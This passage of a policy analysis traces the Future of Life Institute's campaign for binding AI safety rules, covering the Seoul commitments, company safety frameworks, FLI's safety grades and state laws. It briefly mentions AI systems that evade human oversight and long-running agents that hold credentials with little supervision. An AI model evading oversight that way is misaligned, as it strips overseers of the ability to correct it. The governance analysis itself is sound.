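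Tegmark and Ng could both be right about the lobbying. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if governments restrict its open-source rivals, and also if they leave the company itself unrestricted. It could therefore stress extreme dangers when the subject is open release and practical benefits when the subject is licensing. They disagree mainly about the risk. If Ng is right that AI takeover is science fiction, then FLI's 2023 proposal to restrict the release of the most capable open models would have significant drawbacks and little benefit. If he is wrong, rules for applications come too late, because an AI system that evades human oversight could do harm before anyone has built an approved product with it.

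Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decision-making, went further than Ng and used Tegmark's own comparison against Tegmark's position. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about the end of civilisation so that discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms look small. He suspects that FLI's 2023 pause letter served this purpose, because executives such as Elon Musk signed it and then carried on. He also points to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and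 later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril shows that the warning can accompany weak regulation, but not that it causes it, and he offers no direct evidence of what the executives intended. His argument also doesn't fit FLI well. Bello gave FLI and its partners much of the credit for getting the AI Act to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Bello may have overstated FLI's influence, but an organisation that wanted to protect AI companies from European law would hardly have lobbied for this. Kayser-Bril has a better case against executives who warn of extinction and then offer only voluntary rules, and governments can identify them by looking at what speakers ask for after giving the warning.

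### Paris and Delhi

The next two summits moved further away from the focus on safety, a shift Tegmark had complained about. The organisers in Seoul had already left "safety" out of the official name, and so did the later hosts, with the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Soon after Seoul, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron was describing a "battle" over AI in talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance at the time, and CSIS expected safety to become part of governance.

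*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), an essay from the American think tank Brookings, confirmed that policymakers in Paris had moved away from existential risk and welcomed the shift. Brookings disclosed that Meta is an unrestricted donor but said that donations do not influence its findings. The essay's case for waiting rested on the belief that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That has since turned out to be wrong, as AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The essay accepted that governments would eventually have to deal with existential risk, so the faster progress weakens its argument for delay.

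The Paris summit supports Tegmark's claim that attention was shifting, but Macron's ambitions for French industry explain much of the shift even if there was no campaign to distract people. Companies may have encouraged those ambitions, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

Safety was still on the programme in Delhi, where on 20 February 2026 Bengio discussed the international safety report with a panel that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he warned about AI agents that work for long periods, hold access credentials and interact with one another, with less human oversight. The ministers in Seoul had asked for more evidence on such systems. At another session that day, organised by the group AI Safety Connect,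 speakers discussed the widening gap between the spread of AI and the measures to make it safe, according to the Observatory's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Other speakers in Delhi wanted a broader idea of safety. At a session co-hosted by Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, the central argument was that AI systems fail partly because of the institutions, economies and politics around them, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). Better testing of a model would not fix such failures. This argument for widening the agenda does not require dismissing catastrophic risk, and it is compatible with Tegmark's view that governments should address present and future dangers together.

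## FLI's judgement of the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The commitments were voluntary promises about how the companies would handle severe risks from their most capable models. FLI welcomed them but wanted governments to turn them into law. Since then, most signatories have published the documents they promised, but four leading developers have weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

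Ten of the sixteen companies were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty.

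### What the companies promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The first outcome is managing risk. Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment (paragraph I). It will set risk thresholds and explain how it chose them (II). It will describe how it plans to keep risks below the thresholds (III) and what it will do if a model reaches one (IV). Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The company also promises to keep improving its ability to do these things (V).

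Under the second outcome, accountability, the company assigns the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the earlier promises (paragraph VI). Under the third, transparency, it reports publicly on how it is carrying out the other commitments (VII) and explains what part outsiders play in assessing its risks and compliance (VIII).

To demonstrate this, each company would publish a safety framework before the summit in France, setting out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

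The commitments give the companies wide discretion. The companies consider external evaluations and consult their home governments on thresholds only "as appropriate", and they explain how outsiders are involved "if at all". They may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. The definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with weaker models could argue that most of the commitments did not yet apply to it.

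### FLI's response

Speaking to Euronews, FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, welcomed the commitments but said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient" and that the law should contain the necessary standards and oversight. He added that if the companies were sincere, they should support putting their promises into regulation. Outsiders can test that sincerity by watching what a company does when a legislature proposes to make its promises binding.

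Max Tegmark made a related argument to Reuters in a report that Fox News (2024) carried the next day. He wanted companies to prove that their AI services met mandatory safety standards before selling them. Companies would then equate safety with profit and could avoid a public backlash after unexpected harm. Under voluntary rules, a careful company may lose customers to a hasty one while it is still testing. Requiring every company to test before selling would greatly reduce that loss.

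Many others at Seoul also wanted binding rules. In the same report, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that "we need to move past voluntary", and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for flexible laws. Even the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

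### A dangerous model under two sets of rules

The table compares what would happen under the commitments and under the rules FLI proposed in 2023 if a company tested an unreleased model and found that it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | FLI's 2023 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | Public authorities |
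| Who checks the model? | The company, and outside testers if it invites them | Independent auditors and a national authority |
| What must happen before release? | The company decides that its safeguards bring the risk below its own threshold | The model passes the audit, and the authority approves a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| What if the company releases it anyway? | Public criticism, but no penalty | The release is illegal, and the company is liable for harm |

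Under the commitments, the company would first compare the finding with its own framework. OpenAI, for example, rates a model as "High" risk if it gives novices this kind of help, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models. OpenAI then withholds the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient, and the people deciding know what a delay would cost. A company could also raise its threshold if it explained the change publicly.

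FLI's rules would have barred the company from moving the threshold or overruling the auditors. But the authority would have needed staff able to judge the safeguards, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to reliably estimate the probability that somebody would misuse a model to cause mass deaths. The official estimate might have been little better than the company's own guess, though the rules would still have separated the people who judge the risk from those who profit from the release.

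### The case for voluntary promises

The companies came from six countries. No legislature had authority over all of them, and a treaty would have taken years. The Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the commitments, as did two companies from the Gulf. FLI had long wanted China involved, so it had good reason to value the commitments' international reach.

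Voluntary promises are also easier to correct than laws. Nobody in May 2024 knew which thresholds were right, and a law that fixed them could have been wrong for years. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised this flexibility in the UK government's announcement. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. He was right that they would help the public judge, because the companies had promised a particular document by a particular date and outsiders could count those that failed to produce it.

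### What FLI asked for before Paris

FLI tried to make the commitments stricter at the next summit. It published its proposals in *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* on 26 November 2024 and issued a final edition on 6 February 2025. FLI's requests about the commitments are the same in both editions.

FLI wanted the French hosts to ask the signatories for their safety frameworks "well ahead of the Summit" and to make them public for scrutiny. It also wanted France to persuade the leading companies to accept independent third-party verification of their systems. It called for the European Union to include the commitments in its Code of Practice, which guides makers of general-purpose AI on complying with the AI Act, and for other countries to give the commitments a basis in their own laws. It wanted the United States to monitor whether its companies complied and "apply appropriate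 pressure".

Of these requests, only the one for early publication depended on timing. The hosts had eleven weeks before the summit to collect and publish the frameworks when the interim edition came out, but only four days when the final edition did. The request to the US government made sense because nine of the original sixteen companies were American, while the governments that had secured the promises were British and South Korean. In practice, non-profits, including FLI, have done much of the public monitoring.

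### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, had twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025.

| Based in | Published | Partial | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| France | | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | |
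| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on the user's own device. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, which gives eight broken promises out of twenty.

Ten of the twelve North American signatories had published a framework, compared with two of the eight from elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories and only one of the two Emirati ones did what they had promised, and two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. This weakens the best argument for voluntary promises, which was that they could reach companies in places like China and the Gulf.

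Some of the frameworks predate the summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) records a total of twelve by May 2025, three months after the Paris deadline. The deadline probably accounts for much of that growth. Seven months later the total was still twelve, so the companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

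### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework without making the promises in paragraphs II and IV. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is generous, because METR recorded only whether a framework contained each element, not whether the element was any good.

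In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, scored the quality of the same number of frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, with standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. Their main complaint is that many of the promises are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

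By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. This is part of the verification FLI wanted from the leading companies, but the reviews can show only whether a company followed its rules, which may themselves be weak.

### FLI's own grades

FLI publishes its own assessment twice a year. The latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence FLI collected up to 3 June.

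| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
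| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F | F |

The two signatories without a framework in December still had none. xAI had published one but finished below Z.ai overall, so having a framework is a weak indicator of a company's wider conduct. Overall grades fell for four companies and rose only for Meta compared with the previous edition, which FLI announced under the headline "AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments" (Cumming, 2025).

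The grades are weaker evidence than the facts behind them. FLI chose the reviewers, and at least three had links to its 2023 campaigns: Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Encode's leader, Sneha Revanur. The reviewers also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators, so its low marks are not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's study.

The Future of Life Institute's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. All four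 are among the six companies with a complete set of thresholds and halting conditions in METR's comparison, which used Anthropic's older policy.

Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach, and Anthropic published its changes. But paragraph IV makes no exception for matching a competitor, so a company that goes ahead with a model above its own threshold because a rival has done the same would break the commitment as written.

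The companies have a reasonable argument for the exception. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The reviewers answer that if every company waits for the others, none will stop, and they expect "a collective race to the bottom". Both arguments support rules that bind all the competitors at once, which Brakel and Tegmark wanted in 2024.

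### From promises to law

Parts of the commitments are now law, or close to it. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under the Code of Practice, companies define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are much like the threshold in paragraph II, so FLI largely got what it asked of the European Union. No source credits its recommendations for this outcome, however.

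Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral had accepted the European rules but had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

California's SB 53 went further, requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks California law, whereas the Seoul commitments were voluntary. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which FLI has wanted since 2023.

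The promise to hold back a dangerous model has not become much more binding in California, because developers still define their own thresholds. A company could weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. When FLI compiled its evidence, China had no binding national rules that explicitly addressed frontier risks, so Z.ai, which had not kept its Seoul promise, was under no equivalent legal obligation there.

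Brakel's test of sincerity gives mixed results. FLI's reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on regulation. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on the Illinois legislation within a month, and one called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Anthropic does best on this test, but it dropped its own unilateral pledge. A company can sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still refuse to be bound alone, so its support for regulation is poor evidence that it will keep a voluntary promise.

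### FLI's position in 2026

By mid-2026 the companies were again discussing pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that every such call depended on several companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to pause before the others, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

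Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" and still racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging the risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes him as FLI's chair.

The Index ends with two demands that FLI attributes to its reviewers. The first is that the companies treat their promise to pause as a red line, whatever their competitors do. The second is that companies under competitive pressure be subject to external verification and a minimum standard of practice, because safety can no longer rest on self-governance. The first demand relies on the kind of goodwill that Brakel called insufficient in 2024, and it has little chance of success while the companies believe that stopping alone would only help a rival. The second is more realistic in the United States, where the reviewers pointed to the Illinois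 audits as a real means of holding companies to account. They warned that such laws would matter only if the authorities enforced them rigorously rather than as a box-ticking exercise.
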